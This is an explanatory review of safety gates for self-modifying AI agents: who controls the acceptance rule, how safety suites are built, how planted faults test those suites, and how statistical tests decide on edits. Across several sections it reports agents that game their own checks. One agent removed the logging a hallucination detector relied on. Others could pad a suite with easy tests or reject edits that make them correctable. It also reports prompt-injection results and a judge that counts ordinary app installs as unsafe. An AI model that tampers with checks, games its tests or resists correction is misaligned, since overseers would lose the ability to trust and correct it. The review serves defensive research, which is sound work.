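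The boundary also had drawbacks. A fault in the kernel kept the first 16 runs out of the system's memory until Ganesan fixed it. The kernel contained the list of search strategies the agents could try, and Ganesan rewrote it by hand when the strategies proved unsuitable. The first mathematics session after that change improved on a published result. A list of strategies does not grade anything, so it could have stayed in the genome. Ganesan suggests letting the system propose its own strategies through the gate in future.

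### Keeping safety services out of the updater's hands

In robots, an accepted edit can break things that reverting the software cannot repair. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own practice, therefore recommends giving the component that makes updates only the file, network and movement permissions its current experiment needs. It recommends that an independently controlled service keep the emergency stops, workspace limits, safety-critical calibration and the power to approve updates. Wei and colleagues say force and speed limits should also stay outside the editable part.

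Two of the systems in the review come close to this. In ENPIRE, people help build the safety, reset and verification services first, and the coding agents that later improve the robot can use but not modify them. *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robot agents, ties each revision to fixed acceptance checks and to versions that operators can restore. Luo and colleagues note that its updater cannot weaken its own acceptance rule, and that its trial on a real four-legged robot documented how the system ran, not whether revisions improved it.

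Protecting a safeguard from edits does not guarantee that it keeps working. In robots that use the FAN method, an update can change the scale on which the software expresses movements. A movement limit written in the old scale would then need rechecking, even though nobody had edited it. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which versions of the other components each safeguard was validated with, and treating the validation as out of date when any of those components changes.

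### What follows when the agent controls the acceptance rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that good behaviour on tests is not enough once an agent controls which edits to itself count as acceptable. They divide a self-modifying agent into what it can represent, how it learns from new evidence, which edits it accepts, its memory, and its reward. If the agent sets its own acceptance rule and judges edits by their effect on performance, it may come to reject all edits that would make the agent easier for people to correct, because such edits may lower performance. It can still pass its current tests, so people discover the problem only when they try to correct the agent and fail.

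They conclude that a self-modifying agent must behave acceptably now and also remain correctable, which they call teachability. They describe a gate that the agent can loosen or delete as "another object of optimization". They agree that hard limits on an agent's actions are necessary, but point out that these limits do not determine whether it will accept a correction later.

The paper's experiment offers little support for its argument about acceptance rules, which rests on reasoning alone. A small classifier trained for longer than its set limit kept about the same accuracy, while the benefit from a later correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The reported spread of each figure is several times larger than that difference, and the experiment involved no agent that accepted or rejected edits.

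The reasoning's central point holds up well against the systems above. The Infinity Machine, the self-healing harness and RegenHarness all keep the acceptance rule away from the agent that proposes edits. In yoyo the separation is incomplete, since the agent cannot change the configuration of the checks but can write many of the tests they run. An agent can also have some influence without access to the gate. The self-healing harness takes its protected cases from the agent's past sessions, so the gate cannot detect damage to behaviour that those sessions never included.

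But putting the gate outside the agent does not guarantee that corrections get through. For example, a rule that makes an agent ask a person before deleting records might slow the agent down and lower its task scores. The Infinity Machine's gate would reject the rule if either score fell by more than 0.03 or the cost rose by more than half, and the self-healing harness would reject it for a drop of 0.05 in any measured score. This is the result Wang and colleagues fear, and it would happen even though the agent had no control over the gate. A corrective edit from the people responsible for the agent therefore needs a route that doesn't require a gain in capability, though it should still have to pass the safety suite.

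Wang and colleagues also propose testing correctability directly, by giving the agent a fixed correction and measuring how much its behaviour changes. For an agent whose weights never change, a simple version of this test would add a restriction to the prompt, such as a ban on refunds above a certain amount, and check that the candidate obeys it.

### Who approves a change to the suite

A safety suite has to change as people discover new kinds of harm, and the agent may be well placed to suggest new tests. In the Infinity Machine, a scorer proposed by an agent normally takes effect only after a human approves it. In autonomous mode, three automatic checks replace that approval. The kernel tries the scorer on cases with known answers, another agent looks for invalid solutions that the scorer would accept, and after the search, an agent that has never seen the scorer checks the best solution.

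Ganesan ran this mode three times. In the first run, the second agent found that the task relied on an outdated record, and the kernel sent the task back for repair. In the second run, the score rewarded worse solutions, and none of the checks caught it. The task was to sort 31 inputs with fewer comparisons than the record of 180. The record scored 0.455, a worse solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, and a better one with 179 would have scored 0.364. No agent found a solution with 179, so the error did no damage. Ganesan made the same mistake on a chip design task, but cancelled that run before any agent had started. Checking that known better solutions score higher would have caught both errors.

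A new scorer needs to be tested on evidence that it did not help to select. Luo and colleagues describe SEAR, a system in which simulated robots explore by themselves. In one run, the agent saved its own program for recognizing success, and the program was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts that it declared successful. The run's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two similar runs without the program. Luo and colleagues allow the same person to propose, approve, run and judge a change, provided that the four steps do not all depend on the same editable component or unprotected evidence.

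Tightening a rule can require less approval than loosening it. *ARC-2* (2026), a framework for continuous compliance, applies this principle to the range of actions an agent may take. Confirmed signs of drift reduce the range automatically, while expanding it requires human review. Even a long period of good results only makes the agent eligible for that review. The reasoning is that an unnecessary restriction delays some work, whereas an unjustified permission can lead to irreversible harm.

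*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) goes further and sets a limit on an agent's authority that only a new grant from the user can raise. Evidence from the agent's own work cannot raise it, partly because the agent may be able to manufacture that evidence. The limit also restricts what the agent can demonstrate, since an agent without permission to run tests can never show that it passes them.

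If a safety suite requires every test to pass, adding a test can only reduce the set of acceptable updates. The worst outcome is usually rejecting a good update and keeping the current agent. Removing a test or raising the number of permitted harms can let a dangerous update through, so a person should approve these changes. Stricter rules still need some checking, because a faulty new test could block the repair of an agent that is already unsafe.

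Adding tests can also make the suite easier to pass. Suppose the shop accepts any candidate with a harm rate of up to 5%. A candidate that gives away the account in 2 of 20 impostor tasks has a rate of 10%, and the gate rejects it. If the agent adds 30 tasks that no version would fail, the same candidate has 2 harms in 50 tasks, or 4%, and the gate accepts it. The shop can prevent this by requiring candidates to pass each group of tests separately and having a person approve any change to an existing group.

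## What to put in the suite, and how to test the tests

Locking the tests away from the agent protects them but doesn't make them good tests. The shop could search the assistant's prompt for the sentence about the phone code, or scan its scripts for risky code. It could test the assistant with 20 simulated impostors and check the database afterwards, or have a second language model read the conversations and report anything harmful. An unsafe assistant can pass any one of these checks, for different reasons.

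### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it examines | Cost per edit | Damage it catches | Damage it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for required text | The edited files | Almost nothing | A deleted rule | A rule that another line overrides |
| Static scan | Source code, without running it | Little computing, no agent runs | Known dangerous patterns, such as a command built from a customer's message | A deleted check |
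| Behavioural test with a fixed pass condition | Messages, tool calls and the final state of the database | At least one agent run per task | Any harm the condition describes, whatever caused it | Harm in situations that no task creates |
| Language model as judge | The same records | The agent runs plus a model call for each | Harms that are hard to write down as a rule | Whatever the judge misreads |

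The postcode edit and the Grok agent's "always include" rule would both pass a text search, since neither changed the original wording. A text search also wrongly rejects an assistant whose phone-code rule has been worded better without changing its meaning.

*Gate presence is not a safety invariant* (Kumar et al., 2026) addresses the first of these problems. A gate is a safety check inside the agent's harness, such as a step that holds a refund until an employee approves it. The paper proposes a semantic floor, which *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) describes as a test of whether an edited check still behaves like a reference version, not merely whether it is present. The shop could keep a frozen copy of the phone-code step, send the same requests through the old and new versions, and reject the edit if the new version lets through a request that the old one stopped. The wording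 would then no longer matter. However, this test misses any flaw the reference version already has, and it covers only the requests that somebody thought to send.

A check can also stay in place but lose its input. According to So and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that tampered with a check removed the logging that the system's hallucination detector relied on, and a detector without input reports no problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "compliance theater" for controls that visibly satisfy the policy but leave the risk unchanged when the program runs. Its example is a review step that records a rejection but does not stop the rejected action from running.

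Static scanners have a similar blind spot because they look for dangerous patterns in code, not missing safeguards. For example, if an edit to a refund script deletes the check that the amount is no higher than the order price, the remaining code contains no dangerous pattern. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found this kind of loss when language models refined code over several rounds, and existing scanner rules do not capture it. The paper attributes the loss to security requirements that exist only as instructions in a prompt. The model weighs these against its other goals and gradually drifts away from them.

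The paper's remedy is to identify the functions that matter for security, turn them into constraints that a program can verify, and pass each revision through four layers of checks. This cut the rate of hidden security losses from 20.8% to 2.1%. The experiments used single files or small modules. The method also relies partly on function names to find the important functions, so it could miss a validation function with an uninformative name.

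Behavioural tests avoid both problems because they check what the agent does. In one of the two test environments that So and colleagues built, the agent's notes contain another user's working password. A program flags any change to that user's account and any call, other than the login itself, that the agent makes with that user's credentials. It flags these regardless of which rule in the harness failed, or how.

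A fixed condition can still be wrong. One safeguard in that experiment told the agent to check, after logging in, that the account belonged to the right person. That check is itself a call with the other user's credentials, so the program counted it as a harm. Once So and colleagues stopped counting this call, the safeguard alone was enough to prevent the harm. A gate that used the original condition would have favoured edits that deleted the safeguard.

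The database doesn't show every harm either. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each had to book a particular hotel. A web page contained a planted instruction to recommend a different one. Both agents booked the right hotel, but one also repeated the planted recommendation, and the checking program recorded the attack on that agent as successful. A script that checked only the booking would have scored both runs the same. Similarly, if the shop's assistant gives a stranger an address, nothing in the database changes. For such harms, the script has to search the messages the assistant sent.

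A model judge can recognize harms that no rule covers, but it is also the easiest check to fool, and its errors are hard to predict. Even Park and Choi's stricter judge missed many regressions. The judge should at least be a different model from the proposer. A reasonable approach is to use fixed conditions for every harm that leaves a trace in a message, a tool call or the database, and the judge for the rest.

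The cheap checks are still worth including, because they can reject a bad update before the expensive ones run. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a method for improving agents that operate graphical interfaces, first checks which files an edit touches, how large it is, and whether it breaks the syntax or a static rule. It then checks imports, runs unit tests and does a short trial run before paying to run the agent on real tasks. It also asks the proposer to predict how behaviour will change, and a separate validator compares the prediction with the new runs. None of this concerns safety, but the same order would suit a safety suite. If the phone-code sentence is missing, the suite can stop before paying for tests with 20 impostors.

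### Three gates that try to include safety

SafeEvolve edits a safety prompt and a collection of safety skills for small models with 4 billion parameters, changing only one of the two in each edit. The current version and the candidate then run the same tasks with the same model, and programs with fixed rules score the results. The candidate must raise the average score by a set margin. It fails if it introduces a successful attack or helps more with harmful requests. On ordinary work, it fails only if it performs much worse or makes substantially more invalid tool calls.

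Mao and colleagues tested the harness edits separately from any retraining. With the evolved skills, the Qwen3.5-4B model's score for harmful compliance on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step requests, fell from 56.45 to 16.80. Its score on the benchmark's harmless tasks also fell, from 83.09 to 77.46. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 2.37% to 0.92%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 59.79% to 64.95%. The model therefore became less helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as one would expect from an agent that has learned to refuse more.

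The skill collection grew from 26 to 47 entries, and many of the accepted edits had little to do with safety, such as those that taught the agent to resolve ambiguous booking numbers or supply missing arguments to a tool. The accepted edits also led to slightly more runs that were safe but unfinished. Mao and colleagues say much more about accepted edits than rejected ones, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe edits the floors stopped.

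*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's harness into a system prompt, a list of rules, a memory of past failures and a policy for tools. GPT-5.5 studies the records of failed runs, decides which part was responsible, and edits that part. A validity check throws out edits that impose unsupported restrictions, remove abilities unnecessarily or exploit how the test is scored. The edited harness replaces the current one only if its safety score rises and its task score does not fall. Rejected edits go back to GPT-5.5 with the reason, so it can avoid them next time.

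The gate used 15 tasks from a benchmark called Agent-SafetyBench, each in a normal version and under five kinds of attack. With two runs of each version, one pass over the tasks takes 180 runs, and 20 rounds take at least 3,600. Qu and colleagues kept 185 other tasks for the final evaluation. After the 20 rounds, attacks succeeded in 5.5% of cases, down from 8.6% with the starting harness, and the agent finished 47.6% of its tasks under attack, up from 33.5%. An agent with no defences finished 38.7%, so the starting harness had lowered task success by about 5 points, and the edits more than made up the loss.

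GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the runs, which would normally be a reason to distrust the result, but two other findings support it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the edits, the attack rate fell even further, to 4.3%, although the agent then finished only 40.4% of its tasks. On AgentHarm, which was not used in the editing, the harm score fell from 19.8 to 9.8 with GPT-4o as the judge. However, Qu and colleagues report results for whole harnesses, which does not show what share of the proposed edits would have done damage without the gate.

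Some of what SHE counts as safety is debatable. In its main example, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone, and the judge counts the agent's attempt as unsafe. After 17 rounds, the harness has learned to recommend apps and leave the installation to the user, which many people would call unhelpful. A suite defines what counts as harm, and a loop that optimizes against it will enforce that definition even where it is odd.

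The SHE rule also suits only edits meant to improve safety. It requires a gain in safety, so it would reject an edit that makes the shop's assistant faster but leaves its safety unchanged. For edits meant to improve usefulness, the operator has to reverse the rule and require that usefulness rise and safety not fall.

The third gate comes from *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), by Shang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent. Their agent does command-line tasks and writes short skills from its own records. New skills go into storage where the agent cannot see them. To leave storage, a skill must first have the right format. The agent then does 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, and the skill must not lower the success rate. A language model checks, in one call, whether the skill invents facts, contradicts existing skills or recommends unsafe operations. Skills that pass all three checks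 must also improve the measured result of the whole set before the agent may use them.

Over five rounds, an agent without the gate collected 179 skills. Its success rate on 50 tasks rose from 48% to 62%, then fell back to 50%. With the gate, the agent kept 37 skills and reached 72%, though it trailed the ungated agent by 2 points in the second round. However, the agent had derived its skills from these same tasks. On 25 other tasks, the same model succeeded 32% of the time with three hand-written skills and 44% with the gated collection. The margins of error are wide because there were so few tasks. For each round on the 50 tasks, they span about 30 points.

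Shang and colleagues also switched off one check at a time. The final success rate was 10 points lower without the replay on held-out tasks, 8 points lower without the test of the whole set, 4 points lower without the model's review, and 2 points lower without the format check. Shang and colleagues say the replay needs no calls to a language model, which must mean that no model judges the result, because the agent doing the 14 tasks runs on one.

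The paper's strongest argument is for testing updates before adoption. Deleting the 8 skills identified as harmful won back only 1.7 of the 12.3 points that the agent without a gate had lost, because the agent had written later skills while it could see the harmful ones. Also deleting everything descended from those 8 raised the recovery to only 6.7 points. An operator who plans to adopt updates freely and undo mistakes later should not count on getting the old agent back by removing the faulty edit. Restoring a complete saved version is safer, but it also discards the good edits made since.

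This is a weak safety gate. Its replay counts a skill as harmless if task success does not fall. The skill in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that sends configuration files to a server would pass the replay, because sending the files does not lower task success. Only the single call to a language model could block it, and the experiment did not measure harm.

All three are research prototypes that their makers ran on benchmarks. The Tencent paper also describes an experiment, not a gate in one of the company's products. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes somewhat closer to working software. Its acceptance gate adopts only verified gains, and the improvement loop cannot edit the gate. The paper applies this method to Antaḥkaraṇa, an open runtime for agents, where each new capability must pass an acceptance suite that the developers declare in advance. The build and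 test checks of the public coding agent yoyo serve mainly to keep the program running.

### How the suite depends on the edit

A prompt edit can affect any task, because the model sees the prompt in every one. In SafeEvolve's tests on a second small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an evolved safety prompt raised ordinary success on AgentDojo from 44.33% to 52.58% and cut successful attacks from 13.38% to 5.77%. On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents with tools, the same prompt lowered ordinary success from 20.00% to 11.67%. A gate with tasks from only one of these benchmarks would have missed either the gains or the loss. After a prompt edit, the whole behavioural suite has to run, including the parts that seem unrelated to the changed line.

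A skill does nothing until the agent loads it, so a test in which the agent ignores the skill can't show whether it is safe. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses ordinary code to check that an edit took effect during the test run before giving the edit any credit. A safety suite should include the same check, so that a skill no test loaded counts as untested and stays out. For each new skill, the suite should contain at least two tasks that call for it, one in a harmless situation and one with hostile input, such as an archive file built to overwrite system files.

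Skills also affect each other. When Shang and colleagues admitted every skill that had passed the individual checks, the collection grew from 37 to 58 skills and the success rate fell. The suite must therefore also run on the complete set. Such a test still reveals only the combinations that its runs happen to activate, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*.

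Notes in memory need much the same treatment as skills, but the suite should also test whether a note influences actions it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues separate the permission to store something from the authority to let it influence an action. For example, the shop's assistant may remember that a customer once received a refund without a receipt. The test is whether it gives the next customer a refund because of that note.

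Code edits take the least compute to check, because much of the work doesn't require running a model. The new code has to compile and pass its unit tests, and a scan can look for known dangerous patterns. The suite should also call each protective function directly with input that it must refuse, to catch deletions that the scan misses. For example, it should send the refund script a request for more than the price of the order. Such a test takes a few milliseconds and gives the same result every time. Behavioural tests are still necessary when the agent decides when to call the code.

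Nobody can review a weight edit by reading it, so everything depends on the tests. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a robot arm experiment that shows how misleading partial checks can be. When stacking cubes, the robot tended to close its empty gripper at the height of the stack and grasp air. The researchers edited a single unit of its neural network, 3,072 numbers, to stop this. They first checked the edited network on recorded situations in which the old one had acted correctly, and it gave the right gripper command in every situation they had held back from the fitting.

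Then the robot ran complete episodes. On the tasks used for development, the number of times it closed on air at the stack fell from 73 to 5, as intended, but successful stacks rose only from 16 to 17 out of 32. On new tasks, successful stacks rose from 35 to 39 out of 64, because the edit fixed 17 tasks and broke 13. Some of the 13 may be due to chance, and the researchers' own test found no reliable difference, but the check on single decisions had not revealed any of them. After a weight edit, the suite has to rerun every task from beginning to end, because there is no way to tell from the edit which behaviour it changed.

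*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its model's weights in nightly sessions, reruns its tasks and then submits or withdraws the change. It withdrew the change on two of the nights the paper quotes. On another it submitted an edit because it produced clearly fewer malformed actions and the completion rate had not dropped. Those are sensible measures of competence, but an agent like this would also need testing on a fixed set of harmful requests, because retraining for competence alone weakened refusals in the experiments of Shao and colleagues.

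Training for safety does not remove the need to rerun the suite. SafeEvolve retrains the weights and edits the harness, but its algorithm applies the accept-or-reject step only to harness edits, so every weight update is adopted. In one comparison, Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same safety rewards without the evolved harness. Its harmful score on AgentHarm rose from 56.45 to 63.82, and its success under attack on AgentDojo fell from 60.04% to 26.48%. A gate that tested weight updates on a few dozen tasks would probably have detected a change that large.

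### Planting faults to see whether the suite notices

When a suite finds no harm, the agent may be safe, or the suite may be unable to detect harm. Developers can check by breaking the agent on purpose and running the suite again. Software engineers have done this with ordinary programs since the 1970s and call it mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and run the tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes every test, the tests have a gap.

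Suppose the shop's assistant has four safeguards. It sends a phone code before changing contact details, passes refunds above £50 to an employee, shows order details only to the customer who placed the order, and asks customers to confirm before it closes their accounts. The suite has 20 tasks for each safeguard, and a script checks the database and the messages after each task. The current assistant does no harm in any of the 80 tasks.

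An engineer makes four copies of the assistant and deletes one safeguard from each. The copies run the same 80 tasks in a sandbox with invented customers. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks in each group led to harm.

| Version | Contact details | Refunds | Order details | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the phone code | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
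| Without the refund limit | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the order rule | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Without the closure question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate would reject the first three faulty copies and adopt the fourth. The last zero in the first row is therefore not evidence of safety, but without the planted faults it would look as reassuring as the other three.

The run records show why. Every simulated customer in the closure group writes something like "Please close my account, yes, I'm sure," so the assistant has no reason to ask for confirmation and no chance to close an account by mistake. The engineer replaces these tasks with customers who only mention the idea, as in "I'm thinking of closing my account, what happens to my vouchers?" The script checks that the account still exists at the end. Now the current assistant closes 0 of 20 accounts and the faulty copy closes 9, so the suite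 can detect the fault.

Even if the faulty copy had done no harm, the tests might have been fine, because the model may ask for confirmation on its own or another safeguard may block the harm. Telling these cases apart requires a separate kind of test, which removes safeguards in combination. How many harms out of 20 count as a detection is a statistical question, and the answer would not be obvious for a copy that closed only one account.

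A text search can easily catch a deleted safeguard, so the shop should also plant the other kinds of damage that self-edits do. One copy could add "where practical" to the refund rule. Another could add a line to the prompt such as "Always settle the customer's request in a single conversation," which competes with all four safeguards. Three faults for each of the four safeguards make 12 copies. Running each copy on only the 20 tasks for its own safeguard takes 240 runs, fewer than SHE uses in two passes over its tasks. For weight edits, the faulty copy can be a model known to have lost its refusals, such as one of the self-trained coding models that Shao and colleagues tested.

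Human approval steps need the same test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends injecting the failures an approval step is supposed to handle and observing what happens. The test should check that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, that a rejection blocks every route to the action, and that a changed action needs a new approval. At the shop, an engineer could request a £400 refund, have the employee reject it, and check whether the refund still goes through.

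Some planted changes should be harmless, since a suite that rejects everything would catch every fault. The engineer can reword a safeguard without changing its meaning, or add a line about gift wrapping, and the suite should accept either change. This matters most when a language model writes the tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that suites written by models for programming exercises rejected between 58% and 92% of correct solutions. Among suites that accepted one solution already known to be correct, the rate was 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of the suites by Qwen models and 7% to 10% of those by Llama models met that condition.

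The paper also notes that a known-correct solution can be hard to find outside a benchmark. This is less of a problem for safety suites than for most others, because the current assistant can serve as the known-good case, at least for behaviour that people have reviewed. An agent that proposes new tests for its own suite should have to show that the current assistant passes them and that a copy without the relevant safeguard fails them.

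Defects are common even in carefully written tests. *GateTruth* (2026) applied mutation testing to tests for computer chip designs, including 60 from its own reference suite, and 46 of the 60 earned a certificate. Its sole author certified the suite without outside review. *Bounded Loops* (2026) re-examined the checks in a catalogue of 69 automated agent loops after the catalogue's release and found 61 defects. One weakness it names is a test suite that runs over an empty collection and passes. At the shop, this would happen if somebody moved the folder with the impostor tasks. The script would find no impostors, count no harms and approve the edit. A planted fault would expose the problem, because the copy without the phone code would pass too.

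The shop should repeat the planted-fault check because the suite and the agent both change. The check can run automatically whenever somebody alters a test, a scoring script or the simulated customers. Real incidents supply the best new faults. When an adopted version does harm in service, the shop should keep that version and add it to the planted faults. Every later suite must then reject it, or the shop must explain why the harm can no longer happen.

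## Deciding on one edit

Even a suite that detects every planted fault produces only counts of passes, failures and harms, so the shop needs a rule for deciding from those counts whether to adopt an edit. Its best edit so far has the assistant refer customers without a working phone to an employee. With that edit, the assistant completed 76 of the 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 71 for the incumbent. The edit may have helped, but the difference could also be due to chance.

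### Why a higher score can mean nothing

A greedy gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the shop's assistant always completes 61, always fails 19, and succeeds half the time on the other 20, averaging 71. The proposer adds a line about gift wrapping that affects none of the tasks. The edited version still scores higher in about 44% of comparisons, and in each of these the gate accepts an edit that does nothing. In general, if the two versions tie with probability π, the gate accepts an edit with no effect with probability (1 − π)/2. Adding tasks makes ties rarer, so this probability rises towards one half.

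So et al. measured this rate by comparing repeated runs of the same harness on batches of 40 tasks. Even with the model at its least random setting, a greedy gate would have mistaken the unchanged harness for an improvement in 40% of comparisons. A simplified form of the Self-Harness rule, applied to the two halves of each batch, would have done so in 32%.

The gate also accepts edits that make the agent worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into 50 types, and scored every rewrite on 600 tasks not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang then replayed the decisions one at a time, each with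 a fresh set of 16 tasks and usually four candidate rewrites. The greedy gate accepted a rewrite in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the accepted rewrites made the model worse.

Accepted edits also look better than they are. Suppose a candidate is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the comparison's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate will score higher than the incumbent 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average 2.6 points, which overstates its true effect by 7.6 points. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets stronger when the gate picks the highest-scoring of several candidates with noisy scores.

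### Counting wins and losses

Comparing totals wastes information, because both versions run the same tasks. A paired test drops the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. It counts a win for each task that only the candidate completes and a loss for each task that only the incumbent completes. If the two versions are equally good, each of these tasks is like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided test that Quinn McNemar's 1947 paper inspired gives the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many wins. For w wins and ℓ losses, with m = w + ℓ, the probability is

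p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w+1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of m. The gate accepts the candidate if p is below a threshold α, usually 5%. Eight wins and no losses give p = 1/256, or 0.004. Five wins and three losses give 93/256, or 0.36, so an equally good candidate would do at least this well more than a third of the time.

The shop's gain from 71 to 76 could have come from different combinations of wins and losses. With five wins and no losses, p is 0.03, and the gate accepts. With eight wins and three losses, p is 0.11, and with fifteen wins and ten losses, it is 0.21. The greedy gate accepts in all three cases.

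In measurements by So and colleagues, a paired gate at the 5% threshold accepted an unchanged harness in about 1% of comparisons, but it also rejected most small improvements. An edit that raised the true success rate by 7.5 percentage points passed in only 8% of decisions with 40 tasks, while the greedy gate accepted it in 96%. Such an edit gains three of the 40 tasks on average, and even three wins with no losses give p = 0.125. The smallest result that can pass is five wins and no losses. At a 20% threshold, the paired gate accepted the edit 54% of the time, but it also accepted 17% of edits that only deleted a redundant safeguard. An edit that raised success by 27.5 points passed 91% of the time at the 5% threshold.

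The 5% threshold applies to one candidate chosen before the test. If the proposer writes four candidates and the gate tests the best-looking one, the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better can reach 20%, four times the threshold. Dividing the threshold by four brings that chance back to at most 5%, but the candidate then needs at least seven wins, even with no losses.

### A heavier penalty for broken tasks

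McNemar's test gives a broken task the same weight as a newly solved one, although customers may already depend on what the agent could do before. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a gate that weights them differently. It decides on edits to a skill document, a file that holds an agent's workflow and rules for using tools, while the model stays fixed. An edit must meet three conditions:

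1. The wins must outweigh the losses after a penalty: w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1.
2. An exact test must show that the wins are unlikely to be luck, with a probability below α.
3. The losses must not exceed a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

If λ is 2, each broken task cancels two newly solved ones, so the candidate breaks even when two thirds of the tasks whose outcomes changed are wins. In general, the break-even share is λ/(1 + λ). The exact test uses this share, instead of one half, as the probability of a win and computes the chance of at least w wins. With λ = 1, the share is one half and the test is McNemar's test.

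The shop's record is eight wins and three losses. With λ = 2, the penalized gain is 8 − 6 = 2, so the first condition holds. The candidate broke 3 of the 71 tasks the incumbent had solved, or 4.2%, which a cap of 5% would permit. But the loaded coin gives eight or more wins out of eleven 47% of the time, so the gate keeps the incumbent. A record of eight wins and no losses would pass, because the coin gives that result only 3.9% of the time. With λ = 3, the probability rises to 10%, and even that record fails.

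Wang and colleagues compared this gate with a greedy one on five benchmarks covering mathematics questions (LiveMath), spreadsheets, questions answered from search results, office documents (OfficeQA) and simulated household tasks. They tested four models, and the same optimizer, SkillOpt, proposed equal numbers of edits under both gates. The regression rate is the share of solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. With DeepSeek-V4, this gate reduced the rate from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA. The rate fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed at 2.4% in the other.

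If Wang and colleagues counted broken tasks on the same items the gate had checked, the gate itself causes part of this fall by rejecting edits that break those items. The final scores are better evidence. SAGE had the highest score in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.7 points, and DeepSeek-V4's score on LiveMath rose from 34.15 to 48.78. A version with the paired comparison but without the significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, so most of the benefit came from looking at individual tasks.

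Wang and colleagues report single figures without margins of error and do not state the values of λ, τ and α, which they tuned on separate data. They acknowledge that the test covers each comparison separately, while the loop reuses the same validation tasks throughout.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

SAGE and McNemar's test need a number of tasks fixed in advance. The guarantee breaks if testers try to save money by checking the result after every task and stopping once p drops below 5%, because a candidate no better than the incumbent then has many chances to pass by luck. Within the first 20 wins and losses, it would pass at some point about 10% of the time, and the chance keeps growing with more tasks.

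Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a test that allows constant checking. It works like a bet on the candidate:

- The gate starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on one task at a time, ignoring ties.
- A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
- The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring the stake to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, which give 28.8, because nine give only 19.2. Five straight wins would be enough under McNemar's test at 5%, so being able to stop early makes this test somewhat less sensitive.

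Stopping early is valid because the stake doesn't grow on average when the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Wins are then at most as likely as losses, so the stake after the next task averages at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 times its current value. The average stake therefore never rises above 1, whenever the gate stops. If more than 5 in 100 such candidates reached 20 on average, those alone would push the average stake above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and the same argument with a target of 100 gives a chance of at most 1%.

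Shawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that edited their own prompts for school mathematics problems. Each decision used up to 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 measured whether the accepted edits helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. The greedy gate accepted three or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate set. PACE accepted only the removal. With the 3-billion model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and by 54 under the greedy gate, but the greedy result varied so much between the five runs that the gap may be due to chance. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

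In another experiment, no large improvement was available, and the agents gave varying answers to the same problem. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and kept accuracy at its starting level. When Shawn reduced the known improvement to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of those points.

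An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did nearly as well in these experiments, so most of the protection comes from testing at all. Hu and Tang independently tested PACE by replaying single decisions. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in percentage points.

| Rule | 16 tasks | 32 tasks | 64 tasks | 128 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
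| McNemar, 5% threshold | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| McNemar, 20% threshold | +0.12 | +0.31 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| Always choosing the best rewrite | +1.40 | +1.42 | +1.48 | +1.61 |

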